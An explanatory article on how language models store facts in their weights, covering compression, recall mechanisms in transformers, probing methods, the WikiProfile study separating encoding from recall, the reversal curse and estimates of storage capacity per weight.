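# Can a language model tell which facts its weights have kept?

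## How a language model stores facts and how researchers look for them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Training improves these predictions by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In the process, the weights come to store facts, such as capitals, birthdays and which company owns which. The model contains no readable list of these facts, so researchers have to use its answers and internal activity to infer which ones the weights have kept, blurred or lost.

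When asked for Michael Jordan's sport, a language model answers "basketball", a fact that its training text repeats many times. When asked for the sport of Michael Batkin, an unknown person used as an example in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a model can name a sport just as fluently, based only on general patterns in text about people. (Claude, Anthropic's model, has had further training against such guesses and declines to answer the Batkin question.) The wording of the two answers doesn't show which one rests on a stored fact, but something inside the model might.

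### Training as lossy compression

A good predictor of text is also a good compressor of text. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, explain the link through arithmetic coding, a standard way of turning a text into a short string of bits. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols, in proportion to the probabilities that the model gives them. It keeps the part belonging to the symbol that actually comes next, divides that part again, and carries on to the end of the text. In their worked example, the string "AIXI", the first letter keeps the stretch from 0 to 0.45. The second narrows it to the stretch from 0.09 to 0.36, because the model gave that letter a probability of 0.6. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole text, and writing one down takes about

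−log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

bits, where each p is the model's probability for the symbol that came next. A word with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a word with probability 1/1024 costs ten. The expected value of this sum is the cross-entropy loss, the very quantity that training reduces. As *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) puts the consequence, a model with a lower loss on some text can encode that text in fewer bits.

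Compression of this kind loses nothing. With Llama 2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, Delétang and colleagues shrank a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.9% of their size, where the ordinary compression program gzip reached 32.3%. (The comparison leaves out the model itself. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up fourteen times as much room as the text, and with them included the figure is 1,408.9%.)

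A decompressor has stored bits that correct the model wherever it predicts poorly, but a chatbot answering from its weights has only the model. If the weights give someone's true birthplace a probability of one in a thousand, the ten bits needed to correct the answer are missing. In this sense the weights are a lossy store, because they keep the training data in fewer bits than an exact copy needs, and some of it cannot be recovered exactly.

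*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) is the best-known version of this idea. It begins with a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company. The original floor plan showed three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three as 14.13. To save space, the machine stored a single image for regions that looked similar, and it used one image for all three labels. The errors were harder to notice than smudges because the wrong labels were sharp. Chiang regards language models' hallucinations, which are fluent and confident but false answers, as the same sort of compression artifact, plausible enough that people can detect them only by comparing them with the original.

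The comparison overstates the blur in one respect, since models reproduce some passages word for word. A more important difference here is that a JPEG file contains the tables that set how coarsely the encoder rounded each component of the picture, so a program can work out how much detail was lost. Next-word training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the word that comes next, but not for keeping a record of what its weights failed to retain.

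When the weights hold nothing about a person, the prediction with the lowest expected loss spreads its probability over all birthplaces according to how common they are. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed a small model in this state. They trained it on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace, university and employer. The model first learned how common each value was overall. Its performance then plateaued for a time almost proportional to the number of people, before it learned facts about individuals. When it began to learn those facts, it also began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in its training data. The setting is artificial and the model has only 44 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, but the result suggests that as a model learns facts,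 its predictions about unfamiliar people become less spread out, which weakens the one natural sign of ignorance. Readers rarely see the spread anyway, because the program picks one word and prints it.

### From a name to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long row of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vectors one layer at a time. The vector for a token at a given layer is its hidden state, so the hidden state for "Jordan" at layer 10 is what the model has computed about that token, in its context, by layer 10. Each layer adds two things to it:

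new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output.

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part, often abbreviated MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own.

To complete the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a language model first has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan", since neither name identifies the player alone. Attention in the early layers does this at the last token of the name. Feed-forward layers then add what the weights associate with the combination. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) uses the same "Jordan" token in an idealised diagram to show how a single feed-forward layer could both combine the names and retrieve the associated facts. Next, attention in the middle layers carries information from the name to the final word of the prompt, "of", where the model must produce its next word.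 Late layers turn that information into "basketball".

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) provides much of the evidence for this sequence. The researchers tested two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. To see what a hidden state contained, they converted it into a ranking of the vocabulary. In GPT-J, words such as "football", "NFL" and "quarterback" ranked high in the hidden state from a late layer at the end of "Joe Montana". Across subjects, close to half of the top fifty words in the later layers also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off a run of early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

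The researchers traced how information reaches the end of the prompt using attention blocking, which cuts the connection between two tokens over a band of layers and measures how the output changes. Cutting the last token off from the name in the middle to upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the rest of the prompt, which specifies the relation being asked about ("plays the sport of"), reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, and the effect came at earlier layers. So the last token first takes in the relation and then uses it to select one of the many attributes stored in the name's hidden state. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, an attention update at the last token already ranked the final answer first. The same answer had ranked, on average, only about thousandth in the name's own hidden state, so attention was selecting the fact as well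 as passing it along.

Why would feed-forward layers hold facts at all? An earlier paper, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, answers with the formula for such a layer. Leaving out constant terms, it is

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V.

Each row of the matrix K is a key. The layer compares the incoming hidden state x with every key, and the function f turns the matches into strengths, typically setting negative matches to zero. The layer then outputs the corresponding rows of V, the values, weighted by those strengths. This is almost the formula for a lookup table with soft matching. The researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the training passages that activated each key most. Human annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, from passages ending in "substitutes" in a low layer to passages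 about television shows in a high one. In the upper layers, the value tended to favour the word that followed the pattern. The match was exact for up to 3.5% of key-value pairs, which is modest but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

A typical input activated hundreds of keys in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's combined output favoured a word that none of its individual values ranked first, so "memory" here should not suggest one slot per fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found evidence that retrieving a fact also involves several layers. Using 2,000 facts in each of two models with eight billion weights, they looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process a name before the model could give the right answer. The average set had about six members in Llama 3.1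 and eight in Qwen3, counting the input embedding, and often skipped layers in between. For roughly 80% of the facts, they also found a second, deeper set that could produce the right answer. They note that an intervention can force the model to use this second set, but whether it does so in normal operation is unclear.

The roles of attention and feed-forward layers may also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports the familiar pattern in GPT and Llama models, where early feed-forward layers contribute most to recalling facts. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more. One of the three interventions did not show this difference, which the researchers attributed to a weakness in that method.

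Recall can also follow more than one route. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes it as several mechanisms whose contributions add up. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports something similar for questions whose answer depends on the year. In four open models, one route passed through the subject's hidden state and another read the year directly at the end of the prompt. The models used both routes for most questions.

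Despite all this, the three steps still roughly describe where information travels, but they don't identify a place to check whether a given fact is present. To find a sign that the model has kept a fact, researchers have to examine the hidden states as they form during an answer.

### Reading hidden states and intervening in them

The most common tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from hidden states. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to detect which relation a model was about to complete, such as the one between a parent and a child. Their probes used what each attention head, one of the parallel units of an attention layer, adds to the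 hidden state just before the second name appears. With five relations to choose from and five training examples of each, the best probes were right about 90% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form a simple classifier can extract, but not that the model uses it. Later layers may ignore the direction the probe found, or the probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property of interest. Popovič and Färber likewise warn that their analysis of which heads and words drove the probe's decisions explains the probe, not the model's computation.

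A probe also finds only what its training labels describe. Models represent far more properties than they have neurons, so a single number in a hidden state seldom has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions chosen from a very large set. Each direction is called a feature. In an early, very simple model, Anthropic found features that became active for nouns in mathematics and for function arguments in Python code. It is unclear how much the extra network adds, since *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that the feed-forward layers' own vectors are almost as easy to interpret.

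To test whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to intervene. In steering, they add the direction to the hidden states, or remove it, and observe what happens to the output. When Anthropic researchers removed the "rabbit" concept from Claude's internal state midway through a rhyming couplet, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted the "green" concept, the line ended in "green". Attention blocking is also an intervention, but it acts on the path between two tokens and doesn't show what information travels along it.

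Two measures of a signal's quality are AUROC and calibration. AUROC is the probability that the signal ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 for correctness scores a random right answer above a random wrong one 90% of the time. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence are correct. A signal can do well on either measure and badly on the other. For example, halving all of a calibrated model's confidences leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes the model underconfident.

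### What a signal might be tracking

A probe that separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones fairly well may be detecting that the name in the question is familiar, that stored material about the subject is shaping the answer, or that the answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which these do not all occur together. A model whose training data often mentions "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" together can use that association to answer, falsely, that Obama was born in Chicago. The same association would produce a true answer to the question of which city Obama taught law in. For the obscure Brenda Johnston, the model may answer "Portland" without any association to draw on. The last row of the table adds a name that appeared in the model's training data but about which the model stores nothing else.

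| Question and answer | Familiar name | Recall in progress | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| City where Barack Obama taught law: Chicago | yes | yes | yes |
| Barack Obama's birthplace: Chicago | yes | yes | no |
| Brenda Johnston's birthplace: Portland | no | no | no |
| Birthplace of someone known by name only: a guess | yes | no | only by luck |

Cheang and colleagues sorted wrong answers into these two kinds by blocking attention from the name. They counted an error as resting on an association with the subject, the Chicago kind, if blocking changed the output more than it did on average for correct answers. A probe on the last token's hidden state in Llama 3 8B distinguished correct answers from errors of the Portland kind with an AUROC of 0.93, and from errors of the Chicago kind with an AUROC of 0.69. The cut-off is a convention, because reliance on the name is a matter of degree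 and some correct answers must fall below their own average. Even so, the gap between the two scores is hard to explain if the probe was detecting whether answers were true.

The three properties are correlated in an ordinary set of questions, so they are easy to confuse. When Cheang and colleagues divided subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views, the model answered about 52% of questions correctly for the most visited group and 5% for the least visited. A probe trained on a mix of these groups can score well by detecting only how famous the subject is. Researchers can catch this with questions like the one about Obama's birthplace, where the name is familiar and the association is strong but the answer is false.

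## What counts as a stored fact

To judge whether a signal tracks which facts the weights have kept, researchers need an independent way to identify those facts. With most commercial models they can only prompt the model, and the result depends on the prompt. A model may complete a sentence from an encyclopedia article with the right name but give a wrong name when a plain question asks for the same fact, so the fact counts as stored under the first test but not the second.

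A fact can be in any of four states. It may not be encoded, meaning the weights hold no record of it. It may be encoded but not recallable, meaning the model can reproduce it only in a context like the one where it appeared in training. The model may be able to recall it however the question is phrased. Or the weights may hold no record of it, but the model still infers the right answer from other things it has stored.

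*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) turns these distinctions into a test that needs only a model's answers. Empty shelves are facts the model never stored, and lost keys are facts it stored but can't retrieve.

### Separating encoding from recall

A fact in this framework links a subject, which comes first in the source text, to an object, which comes later. One example is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. "Where did Oasis play their first show?" is a direct question because the answer is the object. "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" is a reverse question because the answer is the subject.

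The researchers put each question to a model eight times, with random sampling switched on so that the answers could vary. A second language model graded the answers. The grade of a question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i),

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Partly correct and evasive answers drop out. Two definitions follow:

- A model **encodes** a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of two encoding tasks.
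- A model **knows** a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for every one of four questions.

Both encoding tasks recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared in the model's training data. In one, the model continues the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before the object. The other replaces the unfinished last sentence with a direct question, because a chat model may continue the passage in a legitimate way that never mentions the fact. The four knowledge questions come without the passage. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one question close to the article's wording and one in everyday language.

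Suppose a model continues the Oasis passage eight times, with "the Boardwalk" five times, the wrong club twice, and "a club in Manchester" once. The grader marks the last answer as partly correct, and it is left out of the grade. The grade is therefore 5/7 (about 0.71), so the model encodes the fact, whatever its grade on the other encoding task. If the model scores 7/8 and 6/8 on the direct questions but 5/8 and 3/8 on the reverse ones, it doesn't know the fact, because 3/8 is below the pass mark.

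The researchers ran the knowledge questions both with and without "thinking", which is text that a model writes to itself before it answers. They never allowed thinking on the encoding tasks, where a model could use it to work out an answer that it hadn't stored. Combining the results gives five profiles, which for the Oasis fact would look like this:

- **Encoding failure:** the model can't complete the passage and can't answer all four questions, even with thinking.
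- **Recall failure:** it completes the passage but misses at least one question, with or without thinking.
- **Direct recall:** it completes the passage and answers all four questions without thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** it completes the passage but answers all four questions only after thinking, perhaps by first writing down what it can about the band's early days in Manchester.
- **Inference without encoding:** it can't complete the passage, but with thinking it reasons that Oasis formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there in the 1990s, and that new bands played early gigs there.

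A model could also answer all four questions without thinking but fail the encoding tasks. This happened for fewer than 0.5% of facts, and the researchers attributed it to noise.

### What thirteen models had kept

The researchers built a benchmark called WikiProfile from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. It contains 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the two encoding tasks, the four knowledge questions, and a multiple-choice version of each knowledge question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts, wrote the questions and filtered them with the help of web searches. A fact was excluded if any of its questions had several possible answers. Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI then produced about 4.5 million answers. The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for five of the models.

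| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.0 | 19.0 | 20.3 | 43.5 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, which were among the strongest models at the time, encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. But without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro couldn't recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 couldn't recall 34%. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 58% of these facts and GPT-5 recalled 64%. All the models trained to think recovered between 40% and 65%.

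Increasing model size mainly improved storage. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the 1-billion-weight model to 23% in the 27-billion-weight model. Recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, because the larger model still could not recall many of the newly stored facts.

The results hardly depended on the grader, since a second one built on GPT-5 agreed with the first on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 answers. The pass mark also made little difference. When the researchers raised it from 0.5 to 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts.

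The size of the gap between encoding and recall depends on the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two passage tests, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would encode 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66% (0.9⁴), even though the passages and questions were equally hard for it. The real distortion is smaller because a model that gets a fact right in one wording is likely to get it right in another. Still, the difference in standards makes "a third of the facts are out of reach" too strong a reading. GPT-5 failed the four-question standard on about 35% of the facts it had encoded, but it failed the two direct questions on only 17%.

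Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for why thinking helps with questions that need no reasoning. Thinking might make answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by chance. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model recall the stored fact, by producing text that resembles the setting in which it learned the fact. Greater variety can't explain the gains in models trained to think, because these models also became more consistent: they got nearly every answer right on more questions. (Consistency fell in the Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step.) Thinking also recovered less than 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded, compared with 40% to 65% of the encoded ones.

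This pattern suggests better access to stored facts, although it doesn't rule out inference. As Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts from which it could infer it. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, likewise found that reasoning gave models access to simple facts that were otherwise effectively unreachable. But when a model invented facts while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be false. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models don't reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that further training with rewards for correct answers improves this reasoning.

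### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures were concentrated among rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of five points. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Thinking reduced the recall gap to 12.5 points. Earlier work had usually attributed errors on long-tail facts, which appear rarely in training data, to a lack of capacity. For strong models and Wikipedia facts, much of the problem seems to be recall instead. However, the encoding and recall gaps are not quite comparable, because nearly every fact passes the encoding test, which leaves little room for a difference.

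GPT-5 also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. It could answer both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. Both figures require two correct answers, so a difference in standards can't explain the gap. The definition of encoding might still have favoured direct questions, because the encoding tasks have the same answers as those questions. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on all facts, encoded or not, and separately for each type of answer, and found that reverse questions were still harder.

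This is a mild form of the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated with invented celebrities in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained GPT-3 further on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each fact that kept the name and description in the same order. When a question supplied the description, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, and 0% of the time if the name had come first. In the second case, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Models could easily reverse a sentence when it was in the prompt, so the problem lay in what they had learned from training, not in their logic.

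The effect was weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent of 79% of 1,000 celebrities. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues regard this result as tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and because the model may have been trained to avoid questions about private individuals. Llama 1 models without such training also did much better at naming the parent from the child than the child from the parent.

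The difference between total failure on the invented facts and a gap of nine points in WikiProfile probably comes from the training text. Many sources mention a well-known fact, and some put the object first, but a rare fact may appear in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the curse persists even after training on trillions of words because most facts are rare in any collection of text. They trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes part of the problem to the training objective itself.

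Calderon and colleagues argue that a model that fails the reverse question has the reverse fact but cannot reach it, because the disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared when they were multiple-choice. With the answer among four options, nine of the thirteen models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. But the models may not have needed the reverse fact. A multiple-choice version of the Boardwalk question lists "Oasis" among the options, so the model can start from Oasis, recall where the band first played, and choose the option that fits, using only the direction in which it learned the fact. This would match the evidence from Geva and colleagues that a model gathers stored attributes at the subject's name. The weights may therefore contain only a link from Oasis to the Boardwalk, but by the definition above, the fact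 still counts as encoded.

### Right answers without a stored record

The encoding test also has a weakness, since the passage that helps a model find a stored fact may help it guess one that it never stored. For example, a paragraph about a Manchester band of the early 1990s considerably narrows down the possible clubs. The passages in WikiProfile are about 100 words long, which is enough room for such clues.

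Calderon and colleagues tried to remove guessable facts before testing. One filter rejected any object that common sense or an educated guess could supply. Its instructions give "Iran" as an example of an object that is too easy, in a passage that places the Strait of Hormuz between Iran and another country and also gives the strait's name in Persian. Their example of a suitably hard object is Vincent Price, in a passage saying that Michael Jackson's "Thriller" includes a spoken part by the horror actor. Yet Price was one of the best-known horror actors of the period, so a model might well guess his name from "horror actor" alone. Three rounds of such checks, covering difficulty and uniqueness, left 36% of the candidate objects.

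The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, which suggests that the passages rarely make the answer obvious. But larger models are also better at guessing, so this result doesn't show how much of the 95% to 98% comes from stored facts. A more direct check would use passages about events after a model's training ended, which the model could complete correctly only by inference.

Even word-for-word completion is imperfect evidence of storage. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete exactly from the first half. They then deleted these passages from the training data and trained new models, which still completed about 40% of them. Many of the passages the new models completed had near-duplicates elsewhere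 in the data, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. With a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

Near-duplicates are less of a problem for facts, because a model that learned the Boardwalk fact from a differently worded article has still learned it. Predictable patterns are more worrying, because the name of a club or a country may be much easier to guess than twenty-five tokens in a row. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model may answer "Sweden" because it has stored the writer's birthplace or because the name sounds Swedish. Asking eight times gives some protection against scattered guesses, which rarely agree, but none against a model that answers "Sweden" every time because of how the name sounds.

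Reverse questions often guard better against guessing, since a rule about Swedish-sounding names doesn't help a model pick out one person from a description. But a model asked which famous band first played at a Manchester club could still guess Oasis because it is the most famous candidate.

WikiProfile classifies some of these answers as "inference without encoding". *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a summary of the research, attributes this profile to multi-step reasoning or educated guesses. The profile covers at most about 3% of facts in any of the thirteen models. That share is a lower bound on successful inference, because a guess that also works on the passage counts as encoding. WikiProfile can also miss stored facts. A model may have stored a fact that neither encoding task brings out, and an answer that a probe could read from the hidden states doesn't count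 if the model never gives it.

These mistakes matter for the study of internal signals because researchers usually label a fact as known when the model answers correctly. Saynova and colleagues sorted predictions into exact recall, rules of thumb, guesswork and ordinary text prediction, and found that the internal processes differed. Middle feed-forward layers were important for exact recall, while late feed-forward layers at the end of the prompt were critical for guesses and rules of thumb. A probe trained on a mixture of these cases learns from labels that don't separate the different processes.

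The rate of 95% to 98% also applies only to a favourable kind of source. Developers tend to give Wikipedia priority in training data, and the opening of an article contains relatively prominent facts. In Gemini 3 Pro, the rate was almost as high for the least visited fifth of the pages, but those were also Wikipedia pages. Filtering by web search probably made the sample even more favourable, because it discarded facts on which other sources were unclear. Calderon and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to other collections of text, so the encoding rate for facts from, say, a local newspaper could be far lower.

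### Stored facts that the model can't reach

Giving the model a small hint is a more direct way to show that it has stored a fact it failed to recall. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers at least two tokens long, while a random first token lowered accuracy.

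A hint also gives away information. A model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. To control for this, the researchers paired questions with the same type of answer and swapped the answers' first tokens, choosing pairs in which the model had assigned the right and wrong starts about equal probability. They used only questions where the right start was not among the model's own leading candidates. Four models continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. So the models held some information about answers they hadn't produced, but not much. They also couldn't easily use it, since in a further test one of the models was usually more confident when continuing its own wrong start than when continuing the right one.

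Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, found a larger effect with vocabulary. They gave six models dictionary-style definitions and selected the words that a model failed to produce in 21 attempts. Another 20 attempts recovered 11% of the English words, while giving the correct first letter recovered 62%. The same method recovered only 2% of 300 facts that were not about words, so the result for words can't simply be carried over to facts. Sok and colleagues may have had more success with factual questions partly because tokens are often longer than letters.

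Xia and colleagues also tested whether signals from the model could identify the kind of failure. They divided the words that a model failed to name into those it could still pick out from four options and those it couldn't, a rough indication of whether it had stored them. Measures such as a probe on the hidden states and the variety of the sampled answers could predict whether the model would fail to name a word, with AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.84, but none could reliably tell the two kinds of failure apart. The models' reports that a word was on the tip of their tongue were about equally common in both groups.

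Whether a model has stored a fact is therefore a separate question from whether it can recall the fact now, and a signal can indicate one without indicating the other. In WikiProfile, GPT-5 could not directly recall 38.5% of the facts, but it had encoded nearly nine in ten of those. A signal that predicted these failures perfectly would be a very poor guide to which facts were missing from the weights. A perfect signal of storage would be just as poor at predicting failure, since it would be positive for 95% of the facts, including most of those that GPT-5 couldn't directly recall.

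## Which facts are lost: storage limits and fact frequency

The strongest models had encoded nearly every fact in WikiProfile, but those facts come from the openings of Wikipedia articles, a tiny part of a language model's training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that a model can store about 3.6 bits per weight. Their example of a model with eight billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would then have about one bit of storage for every 520 tokens, so it could not store most of the text exactly. Whether a model keeps a given fact depends on how much its weights can hold and how often the training text repeats the fact.

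### How much the weights can hold

Researchers measure capacity by training a model on data with a known amount of information and calculating how much of it the model has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used biographies of invented people. A program chose each person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, which allows 2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 combinations. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 47.6, so each person's details contain 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. If a trained model gives every correct value a probability of 1, it has stored all 47.6 bits. If encoding the values using the model's probabilities still takes 10 bits, the model has stored 37.6. The researchers added this up over all the people, included a similar term for the names, and divided by the number of weights. They didn't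 count the other words in the biographies.

Models with between one million and 500 million weights stored slightly more than 2 bits per weight when the training text stated each fact 1,000 times, and none exceeded 2.3. Neither changing the number or width of the layers nor removing every feed-forward layer made much difference. Feed-forward layers do much of the storing in ordinary models, but attention layers can evidently store facts without them. With only 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per weight, and models without feed-forward layers stored over a third less than that.

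Morris and colleagues trained models with 100,000 to 20 million weights on strings of random tokens instead of language. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no general pattern could help a model predict it. If a trained model gives each correct token a probability of 1/2, arithmetic coding needs only 64 bits for the string, so the model must have memorised the other 640. With larger training sets, the total memorised grew and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. For example, a model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at 25 million bits, the equivalent of about 35,600 strings. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

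Differences in method probably explain much of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. The random-string total includes every token, whereas the biography total includes only the name and attributes, although the model also needs weights for the English around them. Training on the random strings was also much longer. Each model processed about two billion strings, counting repeats, so it saw each string in a set of 35,600 more than 50,000 times. With a set of eight million, one model saw each string only about 256 times and memorised little more than half as much as it did with smaller sets. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that longer training would raise their figure, but it had doubled when they went from 100 to 1,000 exposures.

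*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and found a capacity of only about 0.8 bits per weight. Measured capacity thus depends on the kind of data and the training schedule as much as on the model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the size of closed models from their factual capacity, using a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

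At 2 bits per weight, a model with seven billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. By contrast, *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. When given too many facts, its smaller test models, with 44 and 69 million weights, could not memorise as many as 95% of them, even after 3,000 passes.

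Most facts in real text are not repeated this often, and they also compete with the rest of the training data for the model's capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the model's capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. For facts that appeared 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a special marker before the useful text, much as a web address might identify a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss at 100 appearances to a factor of 2. A model can therefore fail to store a rare fact even when it has, in principle, plenty of room for it.

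### The cost of storing facts too coarsely

*The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) works out, for an idealised case, what happens to accuracy when there are more facts than the memory can hold. There are N possible questions, and the correct answer to each is picked at random from K options. A learner sees the answers to M questions, compresses them into B bits, and then answers a question chosen at random from all N.

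The derivation starts by counting. There are Kᴹ possible lists of answers to the M questions. A memory of B bits has at most 2ᴮ states, and each state produces one reconstructed list. Suppose that a share D of the answers in that list may be wrong. The list is then acceptable for every true list that differs from it in at most DM places, and there are about

2^(M[h(D) + D log₂(K − 1)])

such lists. Here h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) accounts for the ways of choosing which answers are wrong, and the other term accounts for the K − 1 wrong answers available at each of those places. The reconstructed lists have to cover all Kᴹ possibilities between them, so the number of bits per fact must satisfy

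B/M ≥ log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1).

The smallest D that satisfies this inequality is δ*(B/M), the lowest possible error rate on facts that the learner has seen. On questions it has not seen, the learner can only guess, and it is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. A random question has a probability of M/N of being one it has seen, which gives the coverage-compression bound on the overall error rate E:

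E ≥ (M/N) δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K).

The left-hand term is the cost of storing seen facts too coarsely, and the right-hand term is the cost of never having seen the others. (The formal proof replaces the counting with the rule that a reconstruction can't contain more information about the answers than the memory does.)

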